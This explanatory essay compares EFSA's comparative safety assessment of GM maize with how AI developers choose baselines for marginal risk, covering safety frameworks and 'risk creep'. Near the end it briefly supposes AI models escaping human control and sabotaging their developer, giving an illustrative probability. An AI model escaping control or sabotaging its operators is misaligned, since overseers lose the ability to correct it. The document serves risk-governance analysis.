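# EFSA's comparative safety assessment as a model for choosing baselines in AI risk assessment

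## Where comparative safety assessment came from and why it bears on AI

Comparative safety assessment is how the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's scientific adviser on food risks, judges genetically modified (GM) plants. EFSA's experts compare a GM plant with a conventional plant that people have long eaten, then ask whether any differences could do harm. People who assess artificial intelligence reason in a similar way when they ask how much risk a new model adds to what search engines, textbooks or older models already pose.

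Assessors in both fields make comparisons because they have trouble measuring risk directly. To test a pesticide, a toxicologist can feed animals doses several orders of magnitude above what a person would encounter, find the level at which harm stops appearing, and set a limit well below it. This doesn't work for a whole food such as a genetically modified (GM) potato, because the animal gets full long before the dose is high, and an unbalanced diet may make it ill for reasons unrelated to the new gene. *Safety aspects of genetically modified foods of plant origin* (2000), a report by 27 experts convened in Geneva by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), discusses these difficulties. It notes that very few of the foods people eat today have ever been through a toxicological study. It calls absolute safety "an unattainable goal for any food"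 and asks the narrower question of whether a GM food is as safe as its traditional counterpart.

AI assessors also lack a direct measure. In older industries, regulators can often use a numerical limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe landing, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly have no such figure. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Because these thresholds are better at showing that a harm is possible than at showing how likely it is, many developers fall back on comparison.

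### From substantial equivalence to comparative safety assessment

The food version got its first well-known name in 1993, in *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*, a report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its working group of government experts proposed that assessors ask whether a new food is "substantially equivalent" to a similar conventional one. The phrase came from American medical-device law, under which a maker can clear a device by showing that it resembles one already on sale. The group reasoned that people treat traditional foods as safe because of long experience with them, even where the foods contain natural toxins. Raw cassava root, for example, is quite poisonous, but proper processing turns it into a staple.

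The group's main conclusion was that regulators could treat a substantially equivalent food in the same way as its counterpart and expect no additional safety concerns. Much of the later trouble came from that conclusion, because a reader can take it to mean that an equivalent food is safe and needs no more tests. The group added that where equivalence was hard to establish, further work should focus on the differences. But it passed over a warning from a 1991 FAO/WHO consultation. *Recasting "Substantial Equivalence"* (Levidow, Murphy and Carr, 2007), a history of the concept, points out that the experts at that meeting thought the necessary data on conventional foods were not widely available.

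European law soon treated substantial equivalence as a verdict on safety. A 1997 regulation on novel foods gave companies a simplified procedure, with no risk assessment, for GM foods that were substantially equivalent to existing ones. Several GM foods reached the market this way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require approval before sale. Companies sent in data on chemical composition, and the agency replied with a letter noting the company's own conclusion that its product raised no issue needing review.

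Public anger over GM food then grew, especially in Europe. In 1998 Arpad Pusztai, who led a British government project on animal feeding tests, announced on television that rats had apparently suffered damage to their immune systems and organs after eating GM potatoes. The Royal Society found no convincing evidence of harm, but the dispute drew attention to how regulators tested these foods. A year later Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked substantial equivalence in the journal *Nature* as "a commercial and political judgement masquerading as if it were scientific". They objected that it favoured chemical analysis over biological, toxicological and immunological tests, that nobody had defined the point at which a food stops being equivalent, and that it discouraged research into risk. Two OECD staff members replied that the concept had never been a substitute for a safety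 assessment. The 1993 text gave some support to both sides, though its main conclusion supported the critics, and Levidow and colleagues remark that the defenders listed a range of tests as if these had always been part of the concept. Petetin, in *Precaution and Equivalence*, raises a legal objection, finding substantial equivalence hard to reconcile with the EU's precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before the science is settled.

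The Geneva experts of 2000 made the defenders' reading explicit. They agreed that substantial equivalence is a key step that structures the assessment, but that it "does not characterize the hazard". Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, wanted to drop the concept, but leading governments were too committed to it, so the campaigners settled for redefinition. Codex Alimentarius, the food-standards commission that FAO and WHO run jointly, made the new reading an international standard in its *Codex Principles and Guidelines on Foods Derived from Biotechnology* (2003). Codex standards carry weight in trade disputes. The wording that FAO publishes describes the concept as a starting point and "not a safety assessment in itself". During the negotiations, the US government proposed that the conventional counterpart could itself be a GM food, and the other delegations did not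 accept this. The exchange matters for AI because a developer who measures a new model against a rival's recent model is doing roughly what the US proposed.

Meanwhile, Europe was abandoning the simplified procedure. In August 2000 Italy suspended sales of products from four GM maize varieties that had entered the market through it. The EU's scientific committee on food saw no evidence of a risk to health, but the committee of member states sided with Italy because it held that such products should have had a full safety assessment. The EU's 2003 law on GM food dropped the procedure. EFSA, then a new agency, issued guidance in 2004 that used the term "comparative approach", and the name "comparative safety assessment" followed.

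Levidow and colleagues argue that substantial equivalence was truly demoted in the EU, where a finding of equivalence no longer excuses a GM food from risk assessment and assessors ask for more evidence than before. Where the data on a new protein were thin or worrying, EFSA's experts wanted a 28-day repeated-dose test of the protein and a 90-day feeding test of the whole food, while industry thought a 14-day test was enough. They are more skeptical about the new name, "comparative safety assessment", which official experts used as though the idea had always had this limited role. EFSA's 2011 guidance treats the comparative assessment of plant composition and substantial equivalence as one concept, and some later critics hold that the authority brought the old idea back under another label. The critics seem wrong about the law, since the exemption is gone, but their worry about how far the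 comparison limits later testing is harder to dismiss.

### The logic of the comparison

In its modern form the method has three steps: choose a comparator with a history of safe use, find the differences, and assess those differences for harm. In an example from the OECD text, a potato is given a virus gene so that it makes the virus's coat protein. The comparator is the ordinary potato, including potatoes that have caught the virus naturally. People have long eaten infected potatoes, and nobody has linked the coat protein to poisoning. Assessors then measure how much of the protein the new potato makes and check whether the change has affected anything else, such as starch or the potato's natural alkaloids, which are toxic at high levels. If the protein stays near the level of a natural infection and nothing else has changed, there is little left to assess. If alkaloids have risen sharply,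 a toxicologist would need to assess the increase.

A food's history of safe use applies to the food as people prepare it. Cowpeas contain a substance that blocks a digestive enzyme, and they are safe because people cook them. If someone moves the gene for that substance into another plant, the cowpea's safety record applies to that plant only if people also cook it long enough.

The comparison guides the assessment but does not replace it. According to FAO/WHO's experts, the type and extent of further studies depend on the nature of the differences. This avoids a great deal of useless testing, but a difference nobody measures gets no further study. Greenpeace, which opposed GM crops outright, raised this problem in 1997 using the example of mad cow disease. Sheep offal carried the infectious protein behind scrapie, a disease of sheep, and the chemical analysis and short-term tests used to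 show substantial equivalence would not have detected it. The argument holds whatever one thinks of GM food, because a comparison can clear a product only on the characteristics that someone chose to compare.

### Marginal risk, absolute risk and baseline

AI assessors use a different vocabulary for a similar subtraction. Absolute risk is the total risk, with nothing taken away: how likely the harm is, and how bad, in a world that contains the model. The baseline is the state of affairs, tool or model that the assessor measures against. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds relative to that baseline:

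marginal risk = absolute risk with the model − absolute risk at the baseline

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot undo the release. Suppose the concern is that such a model will help someone poison people, and the baseline is internet search. To use invented figures, the yearly chance of such an attack is 10 in 10,000 when people have only search, and 12 in 10,000 when they also have the model. The absolute risk is 12 in 10,000 and the marginal risk is 2 in 10,000. If a rival released an equally capable open-weight model last year, the chance is already 12 in 10,000 without the new model. Against that baseline, the marginal risk is about zero, although the absolute risk is still 12 in 10,000.

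The three steps carry over to this case fairly well. Search is the comparator. The differences are things the model does that search does not, such as answering follow-up questions, adapting instructions to the materials a person has, or spotting the mistake in a failed attempt. The assessor then asks whether any of these would let someone succeed who would have failed with search alone. Ziosi and colleagues note that Kapoor and colleagues set out an initial framework in 2024 for comparing open models with closed models and with non-AI sources.

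Comparative safety assessment fits AI least well in its choice of comparator. Internet search has a long history of use, but that does not establish a history of safe use. The OECD group defined safety as a reasonable certainty that a food will cause no harm when used as intended and eaten under normal conditions. An assessor who compares an AI model with search is worried about misuse, and some people already misuse search. Showing that the model is no worse than search therefore shows only that it matches a risk society tolerates, which is a weaker result than matching a food that generations have eaten without trouble.

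### How far AI writers have drawn the link

The parallel between the two fields is structural. No AI policy document appears to adopt EFSA's method by name or to use substantial equivalence as its model.

The AI writing closest to this approach borrows parts of biological regulation other than comparative assessment. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025) argues that Australia should draw on its Gene Technology Act 2000 when it writes rules for AI in health care. Yusoff is drawn to the Act's central regulator, expert committees, public consultation, and ban on any dealing with a GM organism that does not fall into a permitted category. The Act regulates an organism because someone used gene technology to make it, whatever the organism is like, whereas substantial equivalence starts with how closely the finished product resembles a familiar one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe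 before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA's oversight of the life sciences for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products.

AI risk researchers do cite a precedent from transport. Ziosi and colleagues liken marginal risk to GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a principle of European transport regulation. It requires a new system to pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. A new metro line, for instance, would have to be at least as safe overall as comparable lines already running.

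GAMAB and marginal risk both need a baseline, but GAMAB also sets a rule under which a system that adds risk fails. Marginal risk is only a quantity, so someone still has to decide how much is too much. If developers may add a little risk each time, and each new model becomes the baseline for the next, total risk can rise a lot without any single release looking bad. GAMAB prevents this as long as the existing system is a fair reference. Railway engineers can usually point to one with years of accident records, but AI developers have not agreed on a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found them comparing new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

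## How EFSA compares a GM plant with its conventional counterpart

A company that wants to sell a GM plant in the EU grows it beside a comparator, measures both and sends the data to EFSA. EFSA's GMO panel, the scientists who write its opinions on GM organisms, judges whether the company picked a fair comparator, ran sound trials and interpreted the results correctly. In the early years, companies made the comparison in such different ways that the choice of statistical method could change the conclusion. The panel therefore proposed common rules in its *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010). Companies now apply under Regulation 503/2013, the EU's rules for GM food and feed applications, and recent trials still follow the 2010 design.

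### Choosing the plants and laying out the trials

Ideally, the comparator shares everything with the GM plant except the new genes. The comparator for maize DAS1131, which the seed company Corteva wants to import into the EU for food and feed, comes close. DAS1131 makes one protein that kills certain caterpillars and another that lets it survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Corteva put the new genes into an inbred line, B104, and crossed the result with a second line, PH4257. The comparator is the same cross made with unmodified B104. Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues checked the pedigree and accepted this cross as the conventional counterpart (*Assessment of genetically modified maize DAS1131*, 2025).

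Comparing the GM plant with its counterpart shows what the modification changed, but not whether the change is large relative to the differences among ordinary maize varieties. To judge that, the company also grows reference varieties, which are commercial non-GM varieties with a history of safe use. The panel asked for at least eight sites, chosen to represent the places where farmers would grow the crop, and at least four replicates per site. A replicate is a block of land containing one plot of every plant in the trial, in random order. Each site needs at least three reference varieties, with at least six different ones across all sites. The trials can all take place in one year if the sites are spread widely enough.

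The panel chose these minimums pragmatically, since nobody had the data to work out an optimal design. One rough check is the number of residual degrees of freedom, meaning the independent information left for estimating random variation after the analysis has accounted for plant types and blocks. Companies grow a herbicide-tolerant plant in two versions, one sprayed with the herbicide it tolerates and one with ordinary weedkillers, because the spray itself might alter the crop. Add the counterpart and three reference varieties, and there are six kinds of plant in four blocks, or 24 plots:

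residual degrees of freedom = (24 − 1) − (6 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 15

The panel advised against trials with fewer than 15, so the minimum design only just meets that threshold at a single site. Corteva slightly exceeded the minimum design. In 2020 it grew DAS1131 for compositional analysis at eight sites in the United States and Canada, with four reference varieties at each site and 16 overall. It used four more sites only to study how the plants grew.

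### Choosing what to measure

The comparison uses two kinds of endpoints. Agronomic and phenotypic endpoints, such as height and days to maturity, describe how the plant grows. Compositional endpoints are the amounts of particular substances in it, including fats, fibre, minerals, vitamins, amino acids and compounds that interfere with digestion. The OECD publishes recommended lists for each crop, and companies may add to them.

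Corteva measured 80 constituents, 70 in the grain and 10 in the forage (the green plant fed to livestock). It statistically analysed 71 of them, leaving out nine grain constituents because more than half the samples contained too little of each to quantify reliably.

The two new proteins need a separate assessment because the counterpart contains neither of them. Corteva argued that they were safe partly by citing similar proteins in ordinary food, but the panel found the evidence insufficient to establish a history of safe use for either one. The panel relied instead on computer searches for similarities to known toxins and allergens, digestion experiments, and tests in mice.

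### The two statistical tests

For each endpoint, the company runs a test of difference against the counterpart and a test of equivalence against the reference varieties. Write G for the true average of the GM plant, C for that of the counterpart and R for that of the reference varieties. Each test starts from an assumption that the data may or may not overturn:

- test of difference: assume G − C = 0
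- test of equivalence: assume G − R lies at or beyond the equivalence limits

The test of difference treats the plants as the same until the data show otherwise. A result that is not significant may mean only that the trial was too small or too noisy, so a company could pass by running a bad trial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vitamin averages 10 units in the counterpart and 8 in the GM plant, with a margin of error of 3 units on the difference. The true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 5 units to a gain of 1. Because that range includes zero, the difference is not significant, even though the GM plant may have lost half its vitamin. The panel's 2010 opinion treats a missed difference as a more serious error in safety testing than a false alarm, and recommends designing trials with at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size that matters.

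The test of equivalence reverses the burden of proof. If the limits in the invented example were 1.5 units either side of 10, the GM plant would fail to show equivalence, because most of the range from 5 to 11 lies outside them. Noise in the data now counts against the company, which can reduce it by running a better trial.

This test needs limits, and for crops almost nobody had set any. Some researchers had borrowed a margin of about 20% from drug testing, where regulators use it to judge whether a generic medicine reaches the blood in the same amounts as the original. The panel saw no reason why that figure should suit raw maize. It decided to estimate the limits from the reference varieties instead:

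equivalence limits = average of the reference varieties ± a margin based on how much they vary

The reasoning is that people already eat all these varieties, so a GM plant within their range is no further from the norm than maize already on sale. The varieties have to grow in the same trials as the GM plant, because published figures also reflect differences in soil and weather. Limits based on such figures would usually be wider, and so easier to meet. The panel allowed them only in rare cases with strong justification.

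The panel calculates a 90% confidence interval around the GM plant's average and sees where it falls. There are four possible categories:

| Category | GM plant's average | Confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Inside the limits | Entirely inside | Equivalent |
| II | Inside the limits | Crosses a limit | Equivalence more likely than not; may need further evaluation |
| III | Outside the limits | Crosses a limit | Equivalence less likely than not; needs further evaluation |
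| IV | Outside the limits | Entirely outside | Not equivalent; needs further evaluation |

A GM plant can differ significantly from its counterpart and still fall in category I. This happens when the modification, or something in the breeding, has shifted a constituent by a small but measurable amount, and the constituent is still within the range of ordinary varieties. A plant can also fall outside that range because its non-GM parent was already unusual, in which case the modification may not be the cause.

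The procedure tests each endpoint separately. With a test of difference at the 10% level, about one endpoint in ten will look different by chance, but the panel still wants companies to report and discuss every significant result. Proving that a plant is equivalent on all endpoints together is much harder, and in 2010 the panel left this for later research. It criticised one earlier study for claiming overall equivalence after finding that calcium, iron, vitamin E and other constituents were not equivalent.

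### Maize DAS1131

DAS1131 differed significantly from its counterpart on 12 of the 71 constituents without the glyphosate spray and on 16 with it. Chance alone would produce about seven differences in each comparison, so some of these are probably real. All of them fell in category I or II except crude fat in grain from sprayed plants, which fell in category III.

Crude fat made up 3.39% of the dry weight of grain from sprayed DAS1131 maize, against 3.54% in the counterpart and 3.48% in unsprayed DAS1131. The reference varieties averaged 3.91%, with equivalence limits of 3.45% to 4.37%, so the sprayed GM maize was just below the lower limit. The counterpart was just above it, so most of the gap between DAS1131 and typical maize already existed in the unmodified plant.

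Further statistics could add little, and the panel considered what the difference would mean for someone eating the maize. The fat content was about 4% lower than in the counterpart, and people get fat from many other foods. Farmers balance animal feed for energy, so they would make up the shortfall. The panel concluded that the change raised no concern. This seems right for a small drop in fat, though the same statistical result for a natural toxin or a scarce vitamin would need a different argument.

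Differences in growth were minor. Unsprayed plants differed in days to maturity and grain moisture, and sprayed plants differed in height and the number of plants standing at harvest. All of these differences fell within category I.

### A maize that combines four modifications

In October 2026 the panel published its opinion on a Syngenta maize that combines four earlier GM maizes through ordinary crossing, which breeders call a stack. Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of genetically modified maize Bt11 × MIR162 × MON 89034 × NK603*, report far more differences than the panel found for DAS1131. The unsprayed stack differed from its comparator on 35 of 66 constituents and the sprayed stack on 39. The differences included protein, starch, iron and most of the amino acids. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences in more than half the constituents, but every difference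 fell in category I or II, so none led to further assessment of food safety.

Syngenta compared the stack with a non-GM hybrid of similar genetic background rather than with the four GM maizes that went into it, although the panel had already assessed each of those and found no safety concerns. A favourable expert opinion on a GM maize is a different kind of evidence from a history of safe use. Comparing each stack only with its GM parents would also let small changes add up from one product to the next. Codex delegations had rejected the use of a GM plant as the counterpart years earlier.

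The GM parents do serve as comparators for a narrower purpose, which is to check whether combining modifications changes how much of each new protein the plant makes. This check requires a plant with the same modification. Syngenta grew the stack beside the four single-modification maizes at three sites and found similar levels of the new proteins.

The stack also revealed a case that the equivalence test could not handle. Its plots had about 2% more plants standing at harvest than the comparator's, a significant difference. The analysis estimated the variation among the reference varieties at zero for this endpoint, so there were no limits to test against. The panel had to assess the difference directly and decided it would not help spilled maize survive in the wild.

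### What critics say

A group of critics argued in 2020 that EFSA draws optimistic conclusions from too little evidence. Their most basic objection is that nobody has shown that measurements of common nutrients and crop traits can predict toxic or ecological effects. A gene may interact with other genes and with the environment in ways that a list of constituents doesn't capture.

The critics also objected to the reference varieties. They argued that only a GM plant's closest non-GM relative can show what the modification did, and that adding many distant varieties creates noise that hides real differences. The panel's procedure answers part of this objection. The test of difference uses the close relative, and in the stack it found dozens of differences even with the reference varieties in the same fields. The varieties matter at the next step, when the panel decides which differences deserve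 attention. A more diverse set gives wider limits, and the company picks the set. The panel checks the choice, but it acknowledged in the 2010 opinion that there is usually no formal mechanism for selecting varieties, and it left the scientists running the study to justify theirs. So the critics are mostly wrong that the varieties hide differences, but they have a point that a more diverse selection makes differences easier to dismiss.

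Their third complaint was that plants passing the comparison face only narrow safety tests, often on a purified protein from bacteria instead of the plant itself. For DAS1131, Corteva tested proteins made in bacteria after showing that they matched the plant's versions in structure and activity. The comparison does narrow what the panel asks for: the panel considered feeding trials with the whole maize unnecessary and gave the comparison as one of its reasons. Corteva ran one anyway because Regulation 503/2013 required it. Rats ate diets containing up to 50% DAS1131 grain for 90 days, and the panel found no harmful effects from the maize. For the stack, the panel also saw no need for animal studies, citing earlier 90-day trials on the four single-modification maizes.

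Finally, the critics accused EFSA of presenting value judgements as science. How much difference is acceptable, which harms count and how much evidence is enough are partly policy choices. Codex members agreed in 2007 that officials responsible for managing risk should settle such choices beforehand, in consultation with interested parties. According to the critics, the European Commission never did this for GM plants, and EFSA made the choices itself.

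The panel's own words support them on this point. In its 2010 opinion, it wrote that the level of confidence to require is "not a statistical decision" but one for risk managers, and then picked a level for simplicity. It also declined to weigh the consequences of approving a plant that is not equivalent against those of banning one that is, calling this outside the scope of risk assessment. But using a 90% interval sets a particular balance between these two errors, whether or not anyone discusses it. This doesn't make the panel's conclusions about either maize wrong, but the numerical rules behind them are less purely scientific than they look.

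### A proposal to drop the counterpart

In 2023 another group of researchers proposed nearly the opposite reform. They observed that assessors discount most significant differences between the GM plant and its counterpart because the values lie within the range of the reference varieties. They therefore suggested that companies could drop the counterpart and the test of difference, and test only whether the GM plant is equivalent to varieties that people already eat. Safety testing could then become part of the field trials that new crop varieties already go through.

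The results for the stack partly support dropping the counterpart, since up to 39 differences in composition led to no further work on food safety. An equivalence test alone would also have caught the low fat in DAS1131. But without the counterpart, the panel would not have known that most of the roughly 13% shortfall in fat against the average reference variety came from the parent lines. It would also have missed the stack's extra plants at harvest, because the equivalence test could not be run on that endpoint. Dropping the counterpart would save money, and assessors would probably miss little that matters for food safety, but they would lose their best evidence of what the modification itself had done.

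### Plants that the law presumes equivalent

The EU has now removed the comparison entirely for some plants. New genomic techniques are methods, such as CRISPR gene editing, that change a plant's DNA at chosen places. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such methods fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that exempts many of these plants from those rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1388 and describes its first category as plants that meet criteria of equivalence to conventional plants.

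Those criteria concern the plant's DNA. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a plant belongs in the first category if its genetic changes are limited in number and type and could have arisen through conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plant like a conventional one. Plants with more extensive changes fall into a second category and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. Lawmakers barred plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from the first category, which would rule out DAS1131 and the Syngenta stack. The law applies two years after it enters into force, so not before July 2028.

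Supporters of the EU law on new genomic techniques point to the crops it could bring. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), these include plants that resist pests and a changing climate, yield more and need fewer pesticides. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called the techniques safe and said farmers had long asked for them. A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations also welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). The scientific argument for the law is that breeders have always produced plants with small genetic changes, and regulators don't require a GM risk assessment for those plants.

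In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents accuse Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. Patents are also disputed. On safety, critics had already argued in 2020 that even a small change to a single gene can have several knock-on effects, and that precise editing does not make them predictable.

A count of genetic changes is quick to check and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't measure the plant's composition, and one small edit can greatly change the amount of a toxin or nutrient. EFSA's field trials would have measured at least some of those changes directly. Conventional breeding carries the same risk, and whether that justifies the exemption depends on how well conventional breeders catch bad plants before they reach the market. For plants in the first category, the EU has brought back something close to the presumption of safety that it abandoned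 for GM food in 2003.

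## Choosing what to compare an AI model with

Corteva could find the comparator for its maize by following the pedigree. AI developers have no such rule, and their choice of comparator can affect whether a new model looks dangerous or harmless. They can compare it with existing tools such as internet search, the world before modern AI, models already available, their own previous model, or human performance.

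### Search engines and other existing tools

An assessor who compares a model with search learns whether it gives people dangerous help that they could not already get. This comparison became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Some researchers had shown that these models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and others answered that anyone could find the same information online. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to make such disputes more productive with a six-step analysis for each kind of misuse:

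1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that, for most kinds of misuse, the research at the time could not establish how much risk open models added. This does not mean that the models added none, just as a non-significant difference in a field trial does not prove equivalence.

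Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, but open image models added considerable risk because users can adapt them to depict a particular person, non-experts can use the adapted version, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. For finding software vulnerabilities, the added risk looked low, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved enormously since early 2024, so anyone who wants to rely on the analysis today would first have to redo it.

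*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) keeps traditional attack methods as the baseline but splits an attack into seven steps and examines AI's contribution to each. This seems a better way to make the comparison, since a model may make one step much easier and leave the others as hard as before.

Policymakers have taken up the same baseline. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends focusing on risks beyond those that society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, has a related exclusion for risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion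 covers only information, so it would not obviously apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself or finds the mistake in someone's failed experiment.

Search is a poor comparator for risks it never posed, such as sabotage of the company that runs the system. Assessors have to examine such risks separately, as EFSA's panel did with the new proteins in DAS1131. Search also keeps changing. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, so an assessor who wants a non-AI baseline has to specify search as it was some years ago.

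### The world before modern AI

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two kinds of baseline that developers often conflate. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

A pre-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, and it doesn't change when a competitor recklessly releases a model. Two leading developers use versions of it to define their danger thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological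 weapon. "Otherwise" here means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The two baselines differ slightly because the second already includes capable chatbots.

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, gave two arguments against a fixed baseline. The first is that a developer that keeps one could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and the second is that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The first argument is more a reason for common rules than a sign that the baseline measures the wrong thing. The second is stronger, because defences change too. If software companies have used AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities, an assessor who assumes the defences of 2023 will overstate the danger.

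### Models already available

Comparing a model with others on the market shows whether releasing it would change the overall risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a developer that restricts its own may inconvenience customers without stopping any attackers.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed company policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group. Of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. Microsoft, for example, considered what a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Several of the six have since rewritten their policies.

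Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, measured risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. The company also committed to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In October 2024 it added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

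Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, puts conditions on this argument. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. The policy also covers the case where all of Anthropic's rivals at the most advanced level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic then commits to match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay its own models until it can.

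OpenAI added its clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, although a company that always stays slightly more protective than the worst performer can still weaken its safeguards as that performer weakens its own. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

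Google DeepMind uses both kinds of baseline. It decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. For misaligned models and models that automate AI research, the factors it lists for judging safeguards on deployment do not include other companies' models.

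Meta's 2025 framework had the most permissive wording. It counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model, so two equally dangerous models could each go unlabelled because the other existed. In April 2026 Meta published a new version, which its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as significantly updated and more rigorous. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by starting from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

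A company that relaxes its safeguards on these grounds needs to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that total risk will not meaningfully rise. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish all this. Developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards though it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret.

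Even if the two models are equally capable, lowering one company's safeguards to the other's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues give three:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the riskier model exists. They may not, and may simply use the best-known one.
- **Easy switching.** Attackers can move to the riskier model with little trouble. An open-weight model may need computing power and technical skill that they lack.
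- **No gain from combining models.** Using both models together gives attackers nothing extra. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one chatbot gives harmful health advice, a second that does the same will harm more people. And if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

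### The developer's previous model

A comparison with the previous model shows what this release has changed. It is easy to make and fairly precise, because the developer knows both models well and can run the same tests on each. The previous model is similar in this way to the close non-GM relative in EFSA's field trials. But that relative has a history of safe use, which is why EFSA compares even a stacked GM maize with a non-GM comparator. The previous model may have been on sale for only a few months, and it includes any risk that earlier models added.

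Small increases can therefore build up. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the last one, and each release uses the full allowance. After ten releases:

total risk = 1.05¹⁰ × original risk ≈ 1.63 × original risk

Risk has grown by about 63%, yet every release has passed. If the developer instead compares each release with a fixed baseline, the second release fails the same 5% limit, because its risk is about 10% above the baseline (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025).

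The same drift happens when developers use one another's models as baselines, and it can happen faster when there are more developers. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Williams and colleagues distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one reckless company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

A developer can use its earlier models as comparators without moving the baseline with every new version. Google DeepMind compares a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, even if other versions came in between. Small gains therefore add up until they trigger another full assessment. That assessment measures the model against the company's capability thresholds, which do not rise just because the previous model was more capable.

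### Human performance

When an AI system takes over work that people do now, such as reading X-rays, assessors naturally ask whether it does the job less safely than people did. But often nobody knows how well the old process works. Outcomes may take years to appear, data may be incomplete, and people treat some long-standing systems as safe only by convention. *MARIA* (2025) addresses this problem with a framework in which assessors compare the AI system directly with the process it replaces, on qualities such as predictability and capability, without calculating the absolute risk of either.

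An AI model that performs as well as a doctor can still pose a greater risk, because it can repeat a systematic error in thousands of hospitals, whereas a doctor who makes the same error endangers only her own patients.

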